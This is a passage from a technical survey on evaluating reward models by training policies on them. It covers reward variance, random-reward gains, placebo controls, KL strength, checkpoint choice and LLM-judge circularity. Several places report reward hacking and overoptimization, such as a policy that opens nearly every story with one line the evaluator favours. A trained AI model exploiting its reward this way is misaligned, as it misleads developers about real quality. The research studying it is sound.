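If all the likely answers score close to r̄, every term in this expectation is small. The objective is then almost flat around the policy, and training has little slope to follow. This would matter less if the slope quickly became steeper once the policy began to move. Razin and others prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

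(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score.

An accurate reward model can still produce low variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. For any starting policy, a reward model could rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the likely ones, which makes training arbitrarily slow. Another reward model could get almost every comparison wrong but score one excellent answer far above the rest, which would make true quality rise quickly. The proof of both results assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. In best-of-N, only the order matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

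A made-up example shows the effect and how it depends on the policy. A prompt has three possible answers: A is excellent, B is decent and C is poor. Reward models R and S both rank them in that order, so they would score the same on any accuracy test. A weak policy writes A 2% of the time and B and C 49% each. A strong policy writes A and B 49% each and C 2%.

| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Variance, weak policy | Variance, strong policy |
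|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.204 | 0.020 |
| S | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.020 | 0.204 |

Under R, the weak policy's average score is 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0 = 0.461, and the variance is 0.02 × 0.539² + 0.49 × 0.439² + 0.49 × 0.461² = 0.204. In the simplified policy, the first push on an answer equals its probability times its lead over the average. For B, this is 0.49 × 0.439 = 0.215 under R, but only 0.49 × 0.031 = 0.015 under S. R is therefore the better reward model for the weak policy, because at the start it moves the policy from poor answers to decent ones about 14 times as fast. The strong policy already gives few poor answers and needs to learn to prefer A to B. S is better for this policy because the first push on A is 0.226 under S, against 0.034 under R.

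Standardizing the scores removes only part of this problem. Using one mean and standard deviation for all prompts sets the total variance to 1, but some of that variance is between prompts and doesn't help the policy choose among answers to the same prompt. In one experiment by Razin and others, ArmoRM, a public reward model that served as the gold evaluator, had a within-prompt variance of 0.256 after standardization, so about three quarters of its variance was between prompts. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt, which scales even small differences up to unit variance. The theory applies less directly there, but the scaling amplifies any noise in a nearly flat reward along with the signal.

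### The same reward models on six policies

In that experiment, Razin and others trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Five of the reward models were imperfect, choosing correctly 59% to 66% of the time on the policy's own answers. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores shrunk a thousandfold on half of the prompts, which kept its accuracy at 100% but reduced the reward variance to 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. The gold score rose more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on ArmoRM's original scores. With longer training, the imperfect models' gains level off sooner and can reverse because of reward hacking.

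After one epoch, the correlation (Pearson's r) between reward variance and the gain in gold score was 0.83, and averaging variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94. But in three variations with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance alone was only 0.26 to 0.41. Each correlation was computed from six reward models, one of which was built to have low variance. These results support using reward variance to detect a reward model whose rewards vary too little to train a policy, but not to rank the others.

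Another experiment directly tested whether the best reward model changes with the policy. It used four public reward models and six policies, with three runs of each combination. The table gives the average gain in ArmoRM's standardized score. The first four policies had only been through supervised fine-tuning, while the last two were Instruct models that Meta had already tuned.

| Reward model (RewardBench score) | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
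|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.124 | 0.099 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | 0.176 | 0.140 | 0.280 | 0.248 | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.320 | 0.248 | 0.097 | 0.091 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.274 | 0.243 | 0.101 | 0.094 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the best policy when training started from Llama-3.2-1B and the worst when it started from the Instruct version. In both cases, the gap between first and second place is larger than the spread between runs. The benchmark leader, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, was best for four of the six policies, though its lead on the last one is within the noise. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its own score always rose the most during training, but it never produced the best policy because it was too inaccurate.

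The rankings aren't very stable, however. When Razin and others repeated the three 1B experiments with GRPO, the four reward models were practically tied on Llama-3.2-1B (0.274 to 0.290), and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B dropped to last on Pythia-1B. The policies are also small, and the gold evaluator is itself a reward model. The results show that the order can change with the policy, but not how to predict which reward model will suit which policy. They don't justify a rule based on lineage either, because the four reward models differ in far more than their base model.

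### Policies that improve on almost any reward

With some starting policies, the quality of the reward seems hardly to matter. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's math-specialized model, with GRPO and replaced this check with progressively worse rewards. The model started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss added 21.4. Rewarding any answer that put something in the required answer box added 13.8.

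By contrast, the scores of Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's open model, mostly stayed flat or fell when the rewards were wrong or random. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect largely disappeared on the 2025 problems from AIME, a harder competition. Those problems were written after the model's training data ended. On them, flawed rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

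Shao and colleagues trace the surprising gains from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of a piece of text. With random rewards, the pushes up and down should cancel on average, but clipping leaves a small net push toward whatever the policy already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards made the policy better or worse by chance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code as part of its reasoning, though it can't run the code, and its answers are correct much more often when they include code. Random and wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

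Part of the reported gain comes from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized evaluations and found discrepancies. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the corrected starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From that corrected score, the random reward added about 6.5 points and the correct one about 14. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that much of the apparent gain came from the policy adapting to a prompt format that had initially lowered its score.

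Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same split between Qwen and Llama, but they attribute it to contamination, the presence of test problems in Qwen's training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this at all. They then generated new arithmetic problems. On these, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly damaged the policy.

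This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test, but it doesn't prove that memory produced the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports layers in the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats questions that were wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's, but the test could still have leaked. Gupta and Joshi list a third explanation, that stronger models benefit from random rewards whatever their family, and judge the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

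Contamination alone cannot easily explain more recent results. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, just after the developers had switched to more selective data. They trained both checkpoints 16 times, each time giving them the same stored answers and the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the policy.

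### A placebo reward

When a policy can improve on coin tosses, its gain over the starting point doesn't measure the quality of the reward model. The remedy is to train the same policy on a placebo reward, with the algorithm, prompts, number of steps and everything else unchanged. The gain then splits into two parts:

Y(reward model) − Y(start) = [Y(reward model) − Y(placebo)] + [Y(placebo) − Y(start)]

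Only the first bracket is due to the reward model's judgment. In Shao and colleagues' main experiment, the correct reward's 29.1-point gain is the sum of 7.7 points in the first bracket and 21.4 in the second. An incorrect starting score doesn't affect the first bracket, because Y(start) appears only in the second.

A simple way to make the placebo is to shuffle the reward model's real scores among the answers to each prompt. This preserves the scores' spread but breaks their connection to the answers. For DPO, the placebo can label a random answer in each pair as chosen. For best-of-N, the placebo is a random pick from the N answers, whose expected score is the policy's ordinary score. A second placebo that rewards only the required format is also useful, because much of a policy's gain may come from learning that format.

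The placebo score cancels out when two reward models are compared, so it can't bias the difference between them. It does show how large that difference could have been. If a random reward already achieves three quarters of the possible gain, a good reward model and a mediocre one will finish close together, and variation between seeds can easily determine which ranks higher.

The placebo needs multiple seeds, as many as the real reward models, because the effect of random rewards varies widely between runs. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo checkpoint on the earlier one's answers, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

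One reward model in Malik and colleagues' experiment accidentally served as something close to a placebo. It scored near the guessing rate, and training on it left Tulu 3 8B SFT at 54.2, almost exactly where it had started. This suggests that the six-point gains from the good reward models came from the reward itself. It also makes the result for the best Llama-based model look worse, since that model did hardly better than a reward with almost no information.

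Nearly all the evidence on random rewards comes from math problems with checkable answers. It is unclear whether a chat policy would also improve under a shuffled reward model, but one placebo run per seed would settle this for a given set-up. This matters because many of the policies in the studies described above were Qwen models. Most had already been instruction-tuned, which may protect them from this effect, since Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains for the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But Shao and colleagues found that models that had already been through reinforcement learning improved little under nearly any reward, so training such a policy may also reveal little about reward models.

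### Which policies to use

An experiment about reward models in general needs starting policies from at least two families. Two sizes of Qwen don't count as two families, because Shao and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to respond alike. The lineage problem suggests building each reward model recipe once on each policy's own branch, so that every policy trains with matched reward models. To measure the effect of lineage itself, the experimenter can train policies P₁ and P₂ with reward models R₁ and R₂, each built from the policy with the same number, and compute

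[Y(R₁, P₁) − Y(R₂, P₁)] − [Y(R₁, P₂) − Y(R₂, P₂)]

A reward model that is simply better adds the same amount to both brackets, so its advantage cancels out. A positive result means that the reward models do better with their own policies. Model families divide text into tokens differently, so using a second family requires training code that converts the policy's answers back to text before scoring them. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. This excluded their Qwen-based reward models, one of which had scored 73.3 on the benchmark.

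The policy also needs room to improve. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, all nine good reward models brought the policy to about the level of the project's DPO model, which may mean that this kind of training could add no more. A low starting score doesn't guarantee that a policy can improve much. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems at the start. With correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. Checkpoints from early in pretraining learned little from any reward. Later checkpoints learned from correct rewards but not from random ones, and with still later checkpoints, some random-reward runs succeeded too. The middle stage is the best for testing reward models, and a short pilot with one trusted reward and one placebo can show whether a policy is at that stage.

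Finally, the policy's answers to the same prompt must vary in quality, or the reward model has nothing to choose between. Malik and colleagues rejected stronger models for their best-of-16 test because too many of the 16 answers were correct. Among Razin and others' six policies, the two Instruct models had reward variances of 0.25 to 0.34, against 0.40 to 0.64 for the Llama models with only supervised fine-tuning, and all four reward models improved the Instruct models by much less. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the best and worst reward models ended 0.008 apart, about the same as the spread between runs.

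An experimenter can easily check the reward variance before any training. Razin and others sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, which is enough to estimate the variance for each pair of policy and reward model. If the variance is low for all the reward models, the policy is probably too uniform and the experimenter should pick another. If it is low for only one of them, that reward model is likely to train this policy slowly, and a different policy may give it a fairer test.

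## Setting the algorithm, the KL strength and the stopping point

After choosing the reward models and the starting policy, the experimenter still has to decide which algorithm to use, how strongly to penalize KL divergence from the starting policy, and when to stop training. These settings can change which reward model ranks first, because the one that improves a policy fastest at the start may also be the first to make it worse.

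### How two reward models can trade places

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a policy's quality rises and falls as training goes on. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each of these models, with PPO or best-of-N, and scored the answers with the gold evaluator.

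The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's own score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. Two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A large a means quality rises steeply at first, and a large b means quality falls more as the policy moves away. (The paper calls them α and β, but β here is the KL strength.) The researchers chose the best-of-N curve after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

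Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more labels of the same kind don't solve this. If a reward model can't represent the true preferences exactly, training finds the best fit for the starting policy's answers. The best fit for a later policy's answers is generally different, however much data there is.

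For best-of-N, two curves cross at d = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₁ − b₂), and for reinforcement learning they cross where ln d equals the same fraction. A crossing beyond d = 1 therefore requires one reward model to have the larger a and the larger b. Such a model scores ordinary answers accurately but has a flaw that the policy can exploit. In the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues, a was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes and b was smaller for larger ones, so the larger models stayed ahead. The curves may cross for reward models built in different ways.

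In a made-up example with the reinforcement learning curve, reward model A has a = 1.0 and b = 0.4, and reward model B has a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The curves cross where ln d = 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, so d is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55.

| KL from the starting policy | Gold score with A | Gold score with B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.68 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 1.34 |
| 55 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.39 |

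A peaks at a KL of about 20 and B at about 55. An experimenter who stops both runs at 20 finds A clearly better, while one who continues both to 100 finds B clearly better.

The algorithm matters partly because it determines how far along these curves the policy gets. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 1.8 at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. PPO can go much further, so it is more likely to expose a large b. That may be one reason benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than PPO results. But the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gain, and reached a higher KL before the policy's quality began to fall.

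DPO and similar methods also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Measuring overoptimization directly

If reward models differ in how soon they mislead a policy, a test could measure that instead of accuracy. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, propose a number for it, γ. They had a policy write 1,024 answers to each of 500 competition math problems and fitted the best-of-N curve of Gao and colleagues to the results. With f as the curve for the gold evaluator and g as the curve for the reward model under test, they computed

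γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

A γ of zero means the two curves coincide. The gold evaluator was either a strong reward model or a check of whether the final answer was correct.

Kim and colleagues compared γ with PPO results, using ten reward models on one policy and nine on another. γ explained more than 70% of the variance in the policies' scores. Measuring γ requires scoring over 500,000 answers per reward model, so they looked for a small benchmark that would predict it. A design copied from RewardBench's math section, which compares one human solution with one flawed GPT-4 solution, explained only 3% of the variance in γ for their math-specialized policy. A design with three correct and three incorrect answers from a variety of models explained 94% when every correct answer had to outscore every incorrect one, and 89% when they averaged over the nine pairs.

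The benchmark that best predicted γ did not best predict PPO results. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. The strict all-or-nothing scoring predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results less well. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a steady learning signal than on an exact ranking.

γ also combines two faults that an experimenter would want to keep apart. A reward model that is a little noisy throughout and one that is excellent until it suddenly fails can have the same γ, though their curves cross. The whole curve is more informative than the area.

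### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give the most detailed recent account of how these settings affect generative judges. For their creative writing task, they trained a gold evaluator from Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label another 21,827 pairs and trained two kinds of smaller Qwen3 judges on those labels. They used supervised fine-tuning for answer-only judges, which output just "A" or "B", and GRPO for thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first.

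The thinking judge agreed with the gold evaluator's labels more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train Qwen3 policies with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy trains on that pair before writing more. They set β to 0.02 and trained for about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared the policy's stories with those from other checkpoints and runs. They used the results to compute Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

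The answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
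| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, or a win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero, but the intervals account only for the sampling of comparisons, not for variation between training runs.

The stopping point affects the size of this lead. From its peak to the end of training, the average policy lost 60 points with an answer-only judge and 130 with a thinking judge. Scoring the final policies would therefore have widened the average lead to nearly 200 points. The best stopping point also depends on the policy. With the 4B thinking judge, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end.

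Which of two judges looks better can depend on the checkpoint, as a comparison between trained and untrained judges shows. With a 4B policy and 4B thinking judges, the policy's rating peaked at 803 under the trained judge and 542 under the untrained one. The trained judge's policy led by 577 to 414 at step 450 but trailed by 501 to 542 at step 460. Its decline from the peak is large enough to take seriously, but the reversal over the last ten steps could easily be noise. These ratings and those in the table above come from separate fits, so their levels can't be compared.

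Training the judge for longer didn't always help either. In a separate experiment, Raychev and colleagues trained policies with seven checkpoints of the same 4B thinking judge. The step-250 checkpoint, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than the step-300 checkpoint, with 82.3%.

They also varied β with an answer-only judge. The policy's peak Elo rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002, the weakest KL penalty they tried, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. On a single rating scale, a 765-point gap means winning almost 99% of comparisons, so β can matter far more than the choice between the two kinds of judge. The matched comparison used a β of 0.02, ten times the best value in this sweep. The sweep didn't include thinking judges, so it's unknown whether the answer-only lead would grow, shrink or reverse at 0.002.

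It is also uncertain whether the answer-only policies write better. Raychev and colleagues had a second judge, Qwen3-235B, compare the best answer-only and thinking policies on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It preferred the answer-only story in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges, or 42 of 80 overall. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The gold evaluator rated the answer-only policies 135 and 269 points higher in those two settings, which implies about 60 wins out of 80 (75%), well outside that interval. Some disagreement is to be expected because the second judge had different instructions and saw each pair in only one order, but its verdicts don't support an advantage of that size.

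Raychev and colleagues acknowledge several confounds in their design. The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The gold evaluator is an answer-only Qwen3 model, and the answer-only judges may share its biases. All the models come from one family, the only task is creative writing, and they picked the peaks using the same ratings that the paper reports. They also found that 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy in the 4B setting began with the same line, so the gold evaluator's high rating for that policy is weak evidence of good writing.

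### Same β, tuned β or equal KL

An experimenter can use the same β for every reward model, tune β separately for each, or compare the policies at equal KL. Which of these is fairest depends partly on the scale of the rewards, since doubling a reward model's scores acts like halving β. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, restate a standard result that shows how strong this effect can be. For whole answers, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty is

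π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. With β = 0.5, the best policy writes the higher-scoring answer e² ≈ 7 times as often as the other. Doubling the reward model's scores raises that ratio to e⁴ ≈ 55, even though β is still 0.5.

Reward scale can affect KL just as strongly. Gao and colleagues observed that a reward model's own score eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL. If the score grows as s·d, where s is proportional to the reward scale, training maximizes s·d − β·d² and settles at d = s/(2β). The final KL is then s²/(4β²), so doubling the scale quadruples the KL.

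This is enough to change which of the made-up reward models A and B wins. Suppose s = 1 for both. With β = 0.1, both runs settle at a KL of 25, where A leads by 1.78 to 1.39. With β = 0.05, they settle at 100, where B leads by 1.39 to 0.79. Doubling A's scores while keeping β at 0.1 moves only A's policy to a KL of 100, and B wins again.

| Rule | What it holds constant | What it hides | Winner in the example |
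|---|---|---|---|
| Same β | The penalty coefficient | Whether another β or reward scale would reverse the ranking | A at β = 0.1, B at β = 0.05 |
| β tuned for each reward model | The search for a good setting | How badly each reward model does at a poor setting | A |
| Equal KL | The distance from the starting policy | How far the policy can safely go with each reward model | A below a KL of 55, B above it |

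Using the same β makes sense for a developer whose β is already settled, or when the reward models have been put on a common scale. Whether scale matters depends on the algorithm. In online DPO, the judge only picks a winner, so there is no scale. Gao and colleagues expect rescaling to make almost no difference to PPO when β is zero, because the optimizer adjusts its step size. Scale cancels in ordinary GRPO, but not in its variant Dr.GRPO, which only subtracts the mean reward.

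Kim and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for every reward model on one policy and 0.08 on the other. On the first policy, three of the ten reward models were process reward models, which score each step of a solution between 0 and 1. The researchers combined the step scores with a geometric mean, so the final reward also lay between 0 and 1, while the other seven models could return any number. Unless the training code rescaled the rewards, the same β probably restrained the policies trained with process reward models much more than the others.

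Tuning β for each reward model answers the more practical question of which one gives the best policy after a reasonable search. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on increasing amounts of preference data, from 116,000 pairs to 2.3 million. They used each one to train Pythia-1B with Dr.GRPO to summarize Reddit posts, re-tuning β for each amount of data. They then measured how often a gold evaluator preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

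| Rounds of preference data | Reward model's average accuracy during training | Policy's final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 21.0% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 63.3% |
| 10 | 57.3% | 55.3% |
| 20 | 59.8% | 64.1% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the gold evaluator on the policy's own answers during training, and it ranks the four reward models in the same order as the win rates. Because β was re-tuned, one unlucky value can't explain the poor result in the first row. But tuning β did not make up for a bad stopping point. The policy in the first row reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, so most of its 42-point deficit against the second row arose late in the run.

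Tuning also multiplies the number of training runs. Ono and colleagues tried six values of β for their main experiments on the smaller policies. Doing the same for ten reward models would take sixty runs. Every reward model should also get the same number of tries, since the best of six tends to look better than the best of three. When Ono and colleagues compared training methods, they tried six settings of their own method's main parameter, but four for one rival and three for another.

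Comparing at equal KL takes fewer runs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping sooner, and didn't change the gold score at a given KL. If that holds, one run per policy with a loose β passes through every distance of interest, so the experimenter can save checkpoints and compare the policies' quality at several KL values chosen in advance. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that this finding may be particularly sensitive to other training settings, so a second β is a useful check.

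KL is also an imperfect measure of how much a policy has changed in ways that matter. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in directions that affect neither reward nor quality, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. A reward model that causes a lot of harmless drift will therefore look worse at equal KL than it really is. Comparing PPO with best-of-N at equal KL is also unfair, because they use KL so differently.

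The most informative setup for testing a benchmark is to standardize the rewards, save checkpoints and report the ranking at low, medium and high KL. If the ranking is the same at all three, the choice of rule hardly matters. If it changes, the benchmark can't be right for every setting, and a single correlation wouldn't show that.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Many studies report the best checkpoint from each run. This is reasonable if a developer could also stop there, but it can change the ranking as well as the scores. Ono and colleagues give both the final and the best win rates for three ways of training the same Pythia-1B policy. One is their own method, SignCert-PO, which gives an answer less weight if a small change in the reward model would turn its reward into a penalty.

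| Method | Final win rate | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.1% |

Dr.GRPO is far behind DPO at the end of training but ahead of it at the best checkpoint. SignCert-PO's lead over Dr.GRPO shrinks from 39 points to about 6 when their best checkpoints are compared instead. Both scores are worth reporting, because the final score shows how stable a method is without early stopping and the best score shows what it could achieve if training stopped at the best point.

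The best score is also biased upward. Every measured score is the checkpoint's true quality plus some luck, and picking the highest score favors checkpoints that got lucky. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, with true win rates of 50%, and each is scored on its own 500 prompts. The standard error is then 2.2 points, and the highest of the ten scores will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run usually share test prompts, which makes their errors more alike and the bias smaller. But Raychev and colleagues chose each peak from about 47 checkpoints, which makes the bias larger. They also report the average of each run's top five, which depends less on a single lucky score, though the five are still chosen for their high scores.

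The bias from picking the best checkpoint doesn't always cancel out when reward models are compared. A run that stays near its peak for a long time has more good checkpoints than one that peaks briefly and then declines, so luck tends to inflate its best score more. This favors the more stable reward model, on top of any real advantage it has.

The remedy is to use one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint, β and any other setting picked by looking at results, and another set to report the score. Ono and colleagues selected every method's settings by the gold evaluator's win rate on the evaluation prompts, so their win rates are probably somewhat too high. Splitting those prompts would have avoided this. The selection rule should also be fixed before training and be the same for every reward model.

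Experimenters can't use the reward model's own score to choose the stopping point. In the run by Raychev and colleagues where the policy fell from 803 to 501, its rating from the judge used to train it rose from 1808 to 1971 over the same steps. An experimenter who kept the checkpoint with the highest reward would have picked one from the decline. Stopping at a KL value or step number fixed in advance avoids this problem without an evaluator, though it may miss the peak.

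Testing on new prompts removes luck from the reported score, but not the evaluator's biases. If a policy has learned to open nearly every story with a line the evaluator favors, it will score just as well on prompts it has never seen.

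## Scoring policies with an LLM judge: where circularity enters

Most studies of reward models use an LLM judge as the evaluator because human votes are slower and more expensive to collect. The evaluation becomes circular when the reward model is also an LLM judge, or has learned from one. The training signal and the final score then both depend on LLM judgments, and any error they share looks like an improvement in the policy. Matching the training settings does not prevent this.

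### How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard produce a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are two widely used tests of chat quality. Each has a fixed list of prompts, a baseline model's answer to each prompt, and a judge that compares the policy's answers with the baseline answers. The policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so a win rate of 50% means the judge rates the policy equal to the baseline model.

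| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805, from five datasets | 500, mostly hard technical problems |
| Baseline answers | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 Turbo | A GPT model that varies between studies |
| Ties | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Correction for style | Length | Length and markdown formatting |

By default, AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. If the judge favors its own text, all policies score too low, but if they write like GPT-4 Turbo, their scores drop the least.

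LLM judges also tend to favor longer answers, so writing more raised a policy's win rate in early evaluations. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then using it to estimate the win rate with that difference set to zero. Arena-Hard has a similar correction that also covers markdown, such as headings, bold text and lists.

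These tests are common outcome measures, and three recent papers use them. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a policy for matching the keywords and style of reference answers. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model and sends that model's uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) smooths a reward model's scores using the model's internal representations of the answers.

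| Study | Source of the training signal | Judge for AlpacaEval 2 | Judge for Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Reference answers and checks written by GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Xu and colleagues | Reward model trained on human preferences, plus DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
| Li, Fu and Guo | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |

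Arena-Hard scores from different judges are not directly comparable. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 37.1 in the study by Jiang and colleagues and 45.7 in the study by Li, Fu and Guo, which used a different judge. Both studies used the same baseline answers, so the judge probably explains much of the gap, though they may also have generated the policy's answers differently. The gap is larger than many of the gains reported in such papers. For example, Xu and colleagues' best policy scored 29.8 on Arena-Hard, against 28.5 for a policy trained with about as many calls to DeepSeek-R1 on randomly chosen comparisons. The confidence interval around each score is about two points either way, and excludes any error from the choice of judge.

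### Where a judge can recur

An LLM judge can enter a downstream experiment at four stages.

| Stage | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Labels the right and wrong answers | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the factuality items in RewardBench 2 |
| Training | Labels the reward model's training pairs, or supplies the reward itself | GPT-4o for the 270,000 preference pairs in the Tulu 3 data |
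| Selection | Picks the checkpoint or β | The gold evaluator that Raychev and colleagues used to find each run's peak |
| Outcome | Scores the finished policies | GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval 2 |

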